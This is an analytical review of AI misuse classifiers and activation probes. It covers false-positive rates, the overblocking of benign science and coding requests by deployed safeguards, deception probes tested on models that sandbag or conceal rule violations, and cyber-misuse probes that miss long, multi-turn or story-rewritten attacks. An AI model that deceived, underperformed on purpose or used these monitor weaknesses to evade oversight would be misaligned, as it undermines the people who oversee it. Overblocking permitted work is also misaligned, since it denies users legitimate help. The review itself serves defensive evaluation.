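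The researchers also reported results for four complete systems:

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 test queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
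| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful test questions. The final system had the lowest rate of these vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single success in about 198,000 queries. Its 95% interval is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all the other systems.

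Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The new architecture explains little of this drop, because their own version of the old design, with separate input and output classifiers, had a rate of only 0.073%. The thresholds, the rules and the traffic may all have contributed. The two figures also measure slightly different things. The older one is an increase in refusals on a small sample, while the newer one is the share of queries flagged during a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it.

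The final system refuses more often than the two-stage system without a probe, but uses about an eighth as much computation. The four systems guarded different models at different times, so differences in traffic may explain part of the difference in refusals.

Nobody labelled the flagged queries in these figures, but the refusal rate still limits the false-positive rate. False positives are only some of the flagged queries, so when harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can be at most very slightly above the refusal rate. A refusal rate of 0.05% allows at most about 500 false positives per million queries.

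The result for specialists is less clear. The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the Haiku classifier did, but the paper doesn't report the rates or any repeat of the earlier tests on chemistry exams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving future training sets by making them more representative of production traffic and by generating more examples that teach the intended boundary.

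### HaloGuard's cases near the boundary

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the second idea on a large scale. Its two guard models classify only prompts, and their rules cover 29 areas of harm, from weapons to fraud. Of the 1,259,451 training records, 35.0% are harmful prompts, 17.2% are broadly harmless prompts, and 47.9% are harmless prompts that come close to breaking a rule, such as a question about how investigators recognise arson.

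This division reflects two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a legitimate request that shares its topic and vocabulary with a harmful one. A baseline false positive is an everyday request that the classifier flags because of some irrelevant feature. The high rate on GPQA chemistry seems to come from boundary false positives, so adding gardening advice to the training set would do little to reduce it.

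For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. They also gave the generator a real prompt, from sources such as ToxicChat and WildGuard's training data, as a guide to length, tone and wording. Both members of a pair followed the same style, so a classifier should not be able to infer the label from style.

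Anthropic dropped some generated near-boundary examples because they added noise, but such examples make up nearly half of HaloGuard's training set. These choices are compatible if the labels are reliable. HaloGuard's developers used a model to check records against the rules and rewrite any that unintentionally included harmful detail.

Selective generation can cause baseline false positives, as it did in an early version of the classifier. The developers had translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The developers corrected this by translating both harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages.

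The smaller HaloGuard model has an average FPR of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts across seven benchmarks. The larger one has an FPR of 3.5%. Both FPRs are far above Anthropic's 0.05%, but benchmarks contain many more difficult harmless prompts than ordinary traffic does. The benchmark results may overstate how well HaloGuard would perform in a new deployment, because some of its real guide prompts came from the training portions of the same benchmarks. The averages also don't measure how much the boundary cases helped.

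### False positives in deployed models

Anthropic's 2026 announcements describe classifiers with a much wider reach than those in its research papers. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, has safeguards for areas including cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model.

*It blocked us at 'hello'* (Claburn, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A session can contain many queries, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above. If a session had 20 queries and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. In a later statement about access to the model, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

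Much of this overblocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company has its classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After outside researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the announcement doesn't give a rate.

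Fortune (2026) reported a similar warning from a spokesperson about the classifiers that restrict help with developing frontier AI models. The spokesperson said users might experience more false positives as Anthropic adapted these classifiers to new threats.

Specialists again fared much worse than average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a harmless science exam, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals by the safeguards as failures. This implies that the safeguards refused roughly two in five of the questions.

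Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated or collected training data to match the new rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

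The 85% drop doesn't measure the change in the false positive rate, because the total includes requests that Anthropic still intends to block, such as professional work in virology and toxicology. The new rules also changed which requests the classifier should allow, so the drop combines a policy change with any improvement in accuracy. The announcement does not say who wrote the new training text.

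Progress has been uneven across later models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), cites Anthropic's claim that the model's cybersecurity classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and adds that flags on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's system card describes a wider cybersecurity margin because the model is more capable, and says the classifiers will still block some benign uses.

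The same month, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but did not give the rates. Whether biologists would agree depends on what counts as a false positive. Blocking a request about legitimate toxicology research is an error if the label means harmful intent, but correct if the policy covers all dual-use work.

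## Activation probes trained on text the monitored model did not write

Anthropic's 2026 probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much of the probe's training text came from a helpful-only model. This mismatch adds a risk for probes because they read the monitored model's activations, which may differ between its own replies and another model's.

### From activations to a score

To train a probe, a developer runs each labelled text through the monitored model and saves the activation vectors from one layer. The developer then fits the probe, a small set of new weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. This is usually done by minimising the binary cross-entropy between the probe's estimates and the labels.

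The main design choice is how to combine the vectors from many tokens into one score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to do this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. In the table, a_s is the activation vector at token s, S is the number of tokens, and θ is a vector of learned weights. The score of a single token is θᵀa_s, the sum of the products of matching entries in θ and a_s.

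| Probe | Raw output f |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/S) Σ_s θᵀa_s |
| Last token | θᵀa_S |
| Maximum | the highest θᵀa_s |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest average of θᵀa_s over T consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | Σ_s w_s θᵀa_s, with w_s = exp(θᵀa_s/φ) / Σ_u exp(θᵀa_u/φ) |
| Attention | Σ_s w_s θ_vᵀa_s, with w_s = exp(θ_qᵀa_s) / Σ_u exp(θ_qᵀa_u) |

The mean probe is the standard linear probe and weights every token equally. The softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with high scores, and a larger φ brings it closer to the mean. The attention probe learns one vector, θ_q, that determines how much each token counts and another, θ_v, that determines whether the token raises or lowers the score.

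Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. One of them, "launder", has a value score θ_vᵀa of 5 and an attention score θ_qᵀa of 4, while the other 99 have value scores of −1 and attention scores of 0. The plain average of the value scores is −0.94, which the logistic function σ converts to 0.28. The attention probe gives "launder" a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 99), or about 0.36, so the weighted average is 1.13, which σ converts to 0.76.

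Learned attention weights can also cause a probe to miss a warning sign. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" had a high value score, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the request as low-stakes.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best in their tests, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. (Very long prompts cause further problems, which Kramár and colleagues designed their Gemini probes to handle.)

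### Why authorship can change the activations

A language model computes its activations from the tokens it has received so far. If a developer feeds the model a reply it wrote earlier, after the same prompt, the activations match those from generation, apart from rounding. Authorship matters because other writers choose words that the model would have been unlikely to choose, and these words affect the activations.

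*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured this effect through the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, H = −Σ p log p, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Five chat models each replied to the same 20 prompts, and the paper measured each model's entropy on all five sets of replies. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own replies. The gap between its own replies and the other models' was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those with about 2 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had no chat training, showed no such gap.

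They also looked for the directions in which a model's activations encode entropy and surprise (how unlikely the latest token was). When they kept the model and chat format fixed but replaced the model's replies with ones from a small Qwen model, these directions became nearly perpendicular to the original ones. A linear probe trained to read entropy from one kind of text should therefore pick up very little from the other. However, the directions that encode harm may move much less than those that encode entropy and surprise.

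A linear probe can easily detect authorship. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise news articles in one or two sentences, and averaged each model's activations over its own summaries and over human ones. A linear classifier separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.985, even without the original prompt. The study compared the models only with human writers, so the classifier may have detected features that many language models share.

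An earlier study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), isolated an authorship-related direction in the model's activations. Adding it during generation made the model claim to have written a text, and subtracting it made the model deny this, regardless of who wrote the text.

If a probe's harmful and harmless training texts have different authors, the probe can learn to separate the texts by style rather than harmfulness as easily as a text classifier can.

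### GPT-4o's text as training data for a Llama probe

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text suggests that the model's output could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than misuse, since a legitimate but anxious question about medication can also be high-stakes. Their main probe used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-4o wrote all of the probe's initial training data.

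When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words to convey the stakes. They therefore had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and type of user. For each pair, GPT-4o then wrote two texts that were as similar as the situations allowed. The resulting set of about 8,000 training texts varied in language, tone, length and format. Because GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes texts, its general style should not have revealed the label.

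Word choice was harder to control. A classifier that only counts words correctly classified 88.9% of the training data, using clues such as "crisis" for high stakes and "whiskers" for low stakes. The researchers removed texts dominated by such words, but the finished probe still made related mistakes. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency", and it missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

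The attention probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out text from GPT-4o, and a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six outside test sets:

| Test set | Content | Test items | Average tokens | False alarms allowed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | conversations with a language model | 2,984 | 276 | 14 |
| ToolACE | generated conversations about tool use | 734 | 804 | 3 |
| MT Samples | medical reports | 604 | 785 | 3 |
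| MTS Dialog | doctor–patient conversations | 86 | 328 | 0 |
| Mental Health | social media posts | 540 | 170 | 2 |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to elicit harm | 1,513 | 23 | 7 |

The training texts were much more uniform, averaging about 99 tokens. Given this difference, 0.916 is a good result, and it did not depend on using Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on the same GPT-4o data scored 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B.

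The result is less impressive at a 1% FPR, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using probes as a first filter, possibly with an FPR of 20% to 40%. That would send at least a fifth of harmless traffic to the second stage, whereas the probe in Anthropic's system passes on about 5.5% of all traffic.

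The argument for accepting the attention probe's lower recall is that it needs much less computation. The researchers estimate that it uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of what a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier uses.

The study tests whether generated text can replace outside text, most of it written by humans. It provides little evidence about self-generated data, because none of the six test sets consists of replies by Llama-3.3-70B. This test suits a probe that reads only user prompts, since the monitored model doesn't write those in deployment either, but a probe that reads replies needs a different test.

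### How close the tests came to real traffic

McKenzie and colleagues say their test sets represent realistic deployment conditions. Most of the texts are real, but the researchers made every set half high-stakes and half low-stakes. This makes precision look much better than it would be on real traffic. At 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 98% of flags are correct on a balanced set, but only about 30% would be correct if 1% of conversations were high-stakes.

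The researchers also removed the difficult cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and they kept only texts with scores of 1 to 3 or 8 to 10 and reasonably high confidence. A monitor on live traffic also has to classify the texts in between. Leaving them out probably made every measure look better, including the false positive rate, because the remaining low-stakes texts were the clearest ones.

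GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, which largely removes concept shift from the experiment. A probe that learned GPT-4o's standard for high stakes would score well even where the people running a real service disagreed with that standard. To check the labels, the main contributors reviewed 20 items from each dataset. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. On Aya Redteaming, which often requires cultural knowledge, these figures fell to 75% and 58%. GPT-4o's labels are therefore reasonable, but the concept of high stakes is vague.

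The 43% figure is also uncertain because some test sets are small. MTS Dialog has 43 low-stakes items, so an FPR of at most 1% allows no false alarms, and the recall depends entirely on the highest-scoring low-stakes conversation. Choosing a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on each set requires labels from that set, so a developer with only generated data would have to guess the threshold.

The probe's errors varied by dataset. On Mental Health, it raised many false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?". On ToolACE, it missed cases where the stakes depended on the deployment, such as an agent reporting routine stock prices to a trading company. AUROC was lower on Aya Redteaming (0.90) than on Anthropic HH-RLHF (0.95) even though Aya's vocabulary was closer to the training data, so a developer could not have predicted which set would be harder by comparing word frequencies.

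### Adding a few target samples

Four of the six datasets had separate development samples, which the researchers used in place of labelled deployment traffic. They trained a probe on the GPT-4o data, then trained it for 20 more passes on a small, balanced set of the development samples. For comparison, they trained other probes on the development samples alone.

Adding just 32 target samples improved the mean AUROC. With more samples, the probes outperformed the best baseline, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the texts. That baseline had no target samples to learn from, so this comparison favours the probes.

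Training on generated and target data together also worked better than training on target data alone. The advantage was very large when target samples were scarce and shrank as their number grew, but it remained at 256 target samples. This fits Tyagi and Heimersheim's finding that model-written examples can supplement a few real ones.

The 32 target samples add only about 0.4% to a training set of 8,000, so their resemblance to the test data must explain much more of the improvement over generated data alone than the increase in size does. However, they resemble the test data in topic, length and format as well as authorship. Mixing the target samples into the GPT-4o data from the start, with each one repeated five times, gave slightly worse results than training on them last.

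The experiment does not count the work of finding the samples. If 1% of traffic is high-stakes, an annotator has to read about 1,600 random conversations to find the 16 high-stakes examples for a balanced set of 32.

### From supplied statements to the model's own replies

Deception probes are a better test of the effect of authorship because they have to judge replies that the monitored model wrote. The best-known example is in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later rebuilt this probe, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how it works.

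Each training example pairs a system prompt that asks for honesty or deception with a factual statement from an existing dataset. The statement is missing its last five words, and the probe is trained on the activations from the last five remaining tokens. The monitored model writes none of the statements under either instruction, so their authorship should not reveal the label.

When applied to a reply, the probe averages its score over all the tokens. The tests used replies by Llama-3.3-70B in several scenarios, including role-play, deliberate underperformance on exams, and an audit in which the model could conceal a possible rule violation. The study therefore measures how well a probe trained on supplied text works on the model's own replies. It does not compare the two as training sources, so it can't show whether training on the model's own text would have worked better.

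Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues intended the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and reported recall of at least 96%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code pooled the token scores from all the benign replies and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. To flag 1% of replies, it should have averaged the scores within each reply first. With this correction, recall on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

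The uncorrected threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of the benign replies, possibly because pooling gives long replies more weight. Suppose 95 benign replies have 200 tokens each, with scores near 0, and five have 4 tokens each, with scores near 2. The short replies contain about 0.1% of all tokens, so the 99th percentile is still near 0. A threshold there could flag all five short replies, an FPR of 5%.

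Cooney and colleagues then tested the probe on other kinds of deception and compared it with a new probe trained on self-generated data. To train the new probe, they had each monitored model answer questions about cities, either honestly or deceptively, and then asked it, "Did you lie?" The probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer. They set both probes' thresholds on Alpaca with the corrected method. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and one minus the FPR, so 0.5 is chance.

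| Test | Supplied statements: balanced accuracy | AUROC | Own replies and follow-up: balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models prompted to lie about facts | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Model prompted to hide what it knows about the user's gender | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Models trained to conceal a behaviour or belief | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On models trained to conceal something, the supplied-statement probe still ranked lies above honest replies 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than chance. If its FPR had stayed at 1%, that would mean a recall of about 5%. The threshold from ordinary chat was therefore badly placed for these replies. The newer probe had the same AUROC but higher balanced accuracy, so its advantage probably came from a better-placed threshold.

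The second row also shows a much larger advantage in ranking. But the two probes differ in their training topics and in where they read the activations, and only the newer one benefits from a follow-up question. The comparison therefore suggests that self-generated data may help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that data.

More variety in the supplied text did not reliably improve accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues used a more varied set of honest and deceptive instructions, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B.

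Some of these errors may also come from the labels. A model that sincerely adopts a role may not represent its false statements as lies, and Cooney and colleagues warn that even a perfect detector might not score 100%.

### Changing the author in training and testing

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Each prompt describes a situation with a sensitive fact, such as a leak of the user's personal data, which the reply can disclose or conceal. In the original dataset, people or leading commercial models wrote a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt. The researchers had the monitored model write its own pairs and used another model to verify them. They obtained usable pairs for about 90% of the prompts.

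Linear probes were trained on either supplied replies or the monitored model's own replies, and each was tested on both kinds, with thresholds chosen to give a set level of recall. The probes trained on supplied replies had the lowest false positive rate when tested on supplied replies, for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They did worst on the monitored model's own replies, where the smaller model's probe flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high recall.

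Training the probe on the model's own replies largely solved this problem for the 70-billion-parameter model. Up to a recall of 90%, the probe's FPR on such replies was about as low as that of a probe trained and tested on supplied replies. When the researchers tested it on supplied replies, however, its FPR rose almost as high as that of a probe trained on supplied replies and tested on the model's own. Training on the model's own replies was therefore better only when the test replies also came from the model.

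This design holds the prompts and the task nearly constant, so topic is an unlikely explanation. However, the supplied replies were shorter and followed the instructions better, so the design does not fully isolate authorship. The self-generated replies also do not fully match those in deployment, because the researchers used special prompts to make the model lie and kept only replies that passed the check.

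Training a probe on a different dataset can be as damaging as training it on text by a different author. When training and test data came from the same source, the false positive rate (FPR) stayed below 3% at 90% recall for models with more than 1 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on MASK, a separate dataset about lying under pressure, and tested them on the original supplied replies. For the Qwen models, FPR exceeded 30% at the same recall. Training on 612 simple true and false statements, much like those in the earlier deception study, worked reasonably well for Llama but produced more false alarms than training on the original dataset.

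## Google's cyber-misuse probes: traffic from another product and longer prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes partly on real user traffic, whereas the deception probes were trained on supplied or generated text. Some designs worked well on short prompts but missed nearly every attack when prompts were much longer than those in the training set. Training on a sample of real traffic protects a classifier only against changes already present in that sample.

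### Training, validation and test text

The harmless training examples include random coding and chat traffic from one Google product, along with data from Gemini's training. For validation and testing, the researchers used traffic from a different Google product. They also chose the threshold on prompts unrelated to coding but tested it on coding prompts.

The cybersecurity experts who curated the attack prompts also curated "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The harmful synthetic conversations start innocently or ambiguously and escalate over several turns to a malicious request. The multi-turn hard negatives discuss security but never become malicious.

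The published breakdown of the training set lists 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, but gives no separate count for the hard negatives.

The researchers trained the probes without long prompts, which they built only for the test. They took short coding requests from the test traffic, had Gemini recall related public code repositories, and pasted the code before or after each request until the prompt nearly filled the context window. The prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. These prompts isolate the effect of length fairly well, but they may not resemble the long prompts that users send.

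### Errors on short and long prompts

The main difference between the designs is how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Besides mean and attention probes, the researchers tested several new designs. One of them, MultiMax, has several heads, each with its own learned weights v_h, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token:

f = Σ_h max_j v_hᵀy_j,

where y_j is token j's activation vector after a small neural network has processed it.

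The researchers selected a compromise design, the rolling attention probe, for further experiments. It calculates an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best.

The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The table gives percentages, and the last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, five of which are not shown.

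| Classifier | FPR, short traffic | FPR, long traffic | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 38.14 |
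| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

On short attacks, the attention probe and the selected probe perform nearly equally. On long ones, the attention probe misses 87.88% and the selected probe misses 3.03%. Validation on short prompts could not have revealed this difference, and a standard academic benchmark would not have either. When the researchers tested their designs on public datasets with no shift between training and test data, the attention probe did about as well as any other.

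The change of product seems to have done less harm than the longer prompts. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts from the new product, and the attention probe flagged 0.3%. But the researchers report no error rate on held-out traffic from the original product, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also did not train a probe without real traffic, so it is unclear how much real traffic contributed to these results.

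### Averages dilute, maxima accumulate

An invented example shows why prompt length causes opposite errors in different probe designs. Suppose a probe gives each token in a 50-token harmful passage a score of 4 and each ordinary token a score of −2, and flags a prompt if the combined score is above 0.

With 50 ordinary tokens around the passage, the plain average is 1, and the probe flags the prompt. With 99,950 ordinary tokens, the average is

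(50 × 4 − 99,950 × 2) / 100,000 ≈ −2.0,

which is almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful passage. The probe misses the attack as soon as there are more than 100 ordinary tokens.

With attention, this failure appears only in longer prompts. If each harmful token gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of an ordinary one, the passage outweighs up to about 5,460 ordinary tokens, which is enough for most chat messages. But in the 100,000-token prompt, the weighted average is still about −1.8, and the test prompts were roughly nine times as long. Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward weights extreme enough for such lengths.

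Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because the harmful tokens score 4 however much code surrounds them. The cost is that every additional harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in a million happens to score above the threshold, independently of the others. The probability that a harmless prompt of n tokens triggers the probe is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

By this formula, the false-positive rate is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000. To keep the rate at 1% for the longer prompt, the probe could wrongly flag only about one token in 90 million. The formula gives only a rough idea of how the rate grows with prompt length, because real tokens are not independent and code is very repetitive.

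Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum filters out isolated errors. If one harmless token scores 12 and its nine neighbours score −2, the maximum is 12, but the window's plain average is −0.6, below the threshold. A window of ten harmful tokens that averages 4 still exceeds it. The filtering is less reliable in the selected probe, which uses learned weights, because a stray token with a high weight can dominate its window.

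The test results broadly fit this account. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks. When the researchers instead used an exponential moving average of its token scores and took the maximum, it missed only 1.73%, but it flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. (They introduce MultiMax partly as a remedy for attention probes that flag too many long prompts, but their attention probe flagged none of the long harmless ones. Its problem was missed attacks.)

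The 82.14% figure for MultiMax is an extreme case. A MultiMax probe with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of the same traffic and missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. Results for several max-pooling probes also varied widely with the random starting point. Choosing the best of 100 starting points on short validation prompts did little to prevent this, because those prompts contain too few tokens to reveal very rare high scores.

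### Training on long prompts or changing the design

The direct remedy is to add long prompts to the training data. This reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34% and gave it the lowest weighted error of any probe, but it also caused more false alarms and made training 22 times as expensive.

Training on long prompts takes more resources because there are more activations to store and move. At an assumed 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 7.4 gigabytes, compared with about 8 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Training sets of long prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to build a system that loaded them in pieces.

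Kramár and colleagues argue that better probe designs achieve similar results without training on long prompts. The evidence on accuracy supports them. Nearly all the published miss rates fit a test of 231 long attack prompts. If that was the test's size, the selected probe missed seven attacks and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

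However, long prompts did influence the choice of design. The researchers developed their new designs specifically to work on long prompts, and AlphaEvolve's search used errors on long prompts to score its candidates. A developer with no long examples might not have known to replace the attention probe. The extra compute matters most when a developer trains many probes, as AlphaEvolve did when it tried about 2,500 designs. Training a single probe takes little compute, so using 22 times as much may be reasonable if the probe will screen a large product's traffic for months.

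### Conversations, jailbreaks and rewritten attacks

Changing how a probe combines tokens solves only part of the problem. The next table shows results, again in percentages, for the test sets that the first table left out.

| Classifier | FPR, short hard negatives | FPR, multi-turn hard negatives | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
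| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 7.04 | 4.92 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 6.71 | 11.48 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 5.37 | 6.56 | 32.05 | 11.28 | 27.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 14.09 | 19.67 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 |

The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. The listed training mix had only 41 harmful ones, which may have been too few. The researchers don't report results with more.

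The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as a story or scenario containing the harmful request. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so another model checked that Gemini's reply to the rewritten request was at least as harmful as a helpful-only version's reply to the original. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, about twice as many as Flash. Experts had worded the attacks in the probe's training data fairly directly, so the change in wording seems to have made it much less accurate.

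Known jailbreaks had the opposite effect. When the researchers applied published jailbreak techniques to the short attacks, the selected probe's miss rate fell from 8.58% to 2.41%. The jailbreak text may itself look suspicious. Its extra tokens may also give a probe more chances to react if the probe takes a maximum over tokens.

Flash missed fewer multi-turn and rewritten attacks than the probes, but it flagged more of the hard negatives, which are legitimate security questions. Using a language model therefore does not remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false positives.

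### How the weights affect the ranking

To produce a single ranking, the researchers weighted each type of error by how bad they considered it, giving errors on ordinary harmless traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and errors on hard negatives 2. They accepted some false alarms on hard negatives because those prompts are close to the subject the probe should detect.

The published test errors match a formula that first averages the rates within each group:

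test error = (50A + 5M + 2H) / 57,

where A is the average FPR on the two sets of ordinary traffic, M is the average miss rate on the five sets of attacks, and H is the average FPR on the two sets of hard negatives. For the selected probe, A is about 0.97%, M is 16.55% and H is 9.10%. This gives 2.62%, which agrees with the published 2.64% apart from rounding.

Because of the averaging, a one-percentage-point rise in the FPR on long traffic counts 25 times as much as the same rise in the miss rate on long attacks. The attention probe's failure on long attacks therefore adds only about 1.5 points to its test error, while the 20-head MultiMax probe's false alarms on long traffic add 36 points to its test error.

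An earlier version of the metric gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With thresholds chosen for those weights, the attention probe missed 92.21% of long attacks but ranked third of 15 classifiers, with a weighted error of 0.94%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranks first under the final weights, ranked eighth. The researchers raised the weight to 5 after seeing how many attacks the classifiers missed, and they published both sets of results. Neither ranking is more correct in general, but a developer who cares about long attacks should check the miss rate for them separately.

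The weighting also makes the totals sensitive to a few prompts. The long harmless set has 812 prompts, so one more false alarm on it adds about 0.05 points to the test error. The 0.11-point gap between the selected probe and the AlphaEvolve design amounts to two such false alarms.

The published error bars are wide, and many overlap. For the probes, they show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best on validation data. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they show the uncertainty from a finite test set. The probes' error bars leave out this test-set uncertainty, so they are probably too narrow.

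Across repeated resamplings of the training runs, the selected probe beat the attention probe trained only on short text in over 99.6% of cases, which is strong evidence that it is better. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51% of cases, which is no evidence of a difference.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model classifier, so Google can run one on every prompt and use a language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. This cascade has two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts with scores in between.

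A cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts. In an invented set of 1,000 prompts, suppose the probe is confident about 920 and uncertain about 80:

| | Probe errors | Flash errors |
|---|---|---|
| 920 confident cases | 9 | 18 |
| 80 uncertain cases | 24 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 33 | 26 |

The cascade uses the probe for the first row and Flash for the second, and makes only 17 errors.

To find good thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify prompts from both ends of its score range instead, starting with those that add the least error per language-model call saved. Some of these changes reduce the error, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. The best thresholds give the lowest total error.

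By this method, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts that reach Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. It also chose the best operating point by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. The error bars for the cascade and its competitors overlap.

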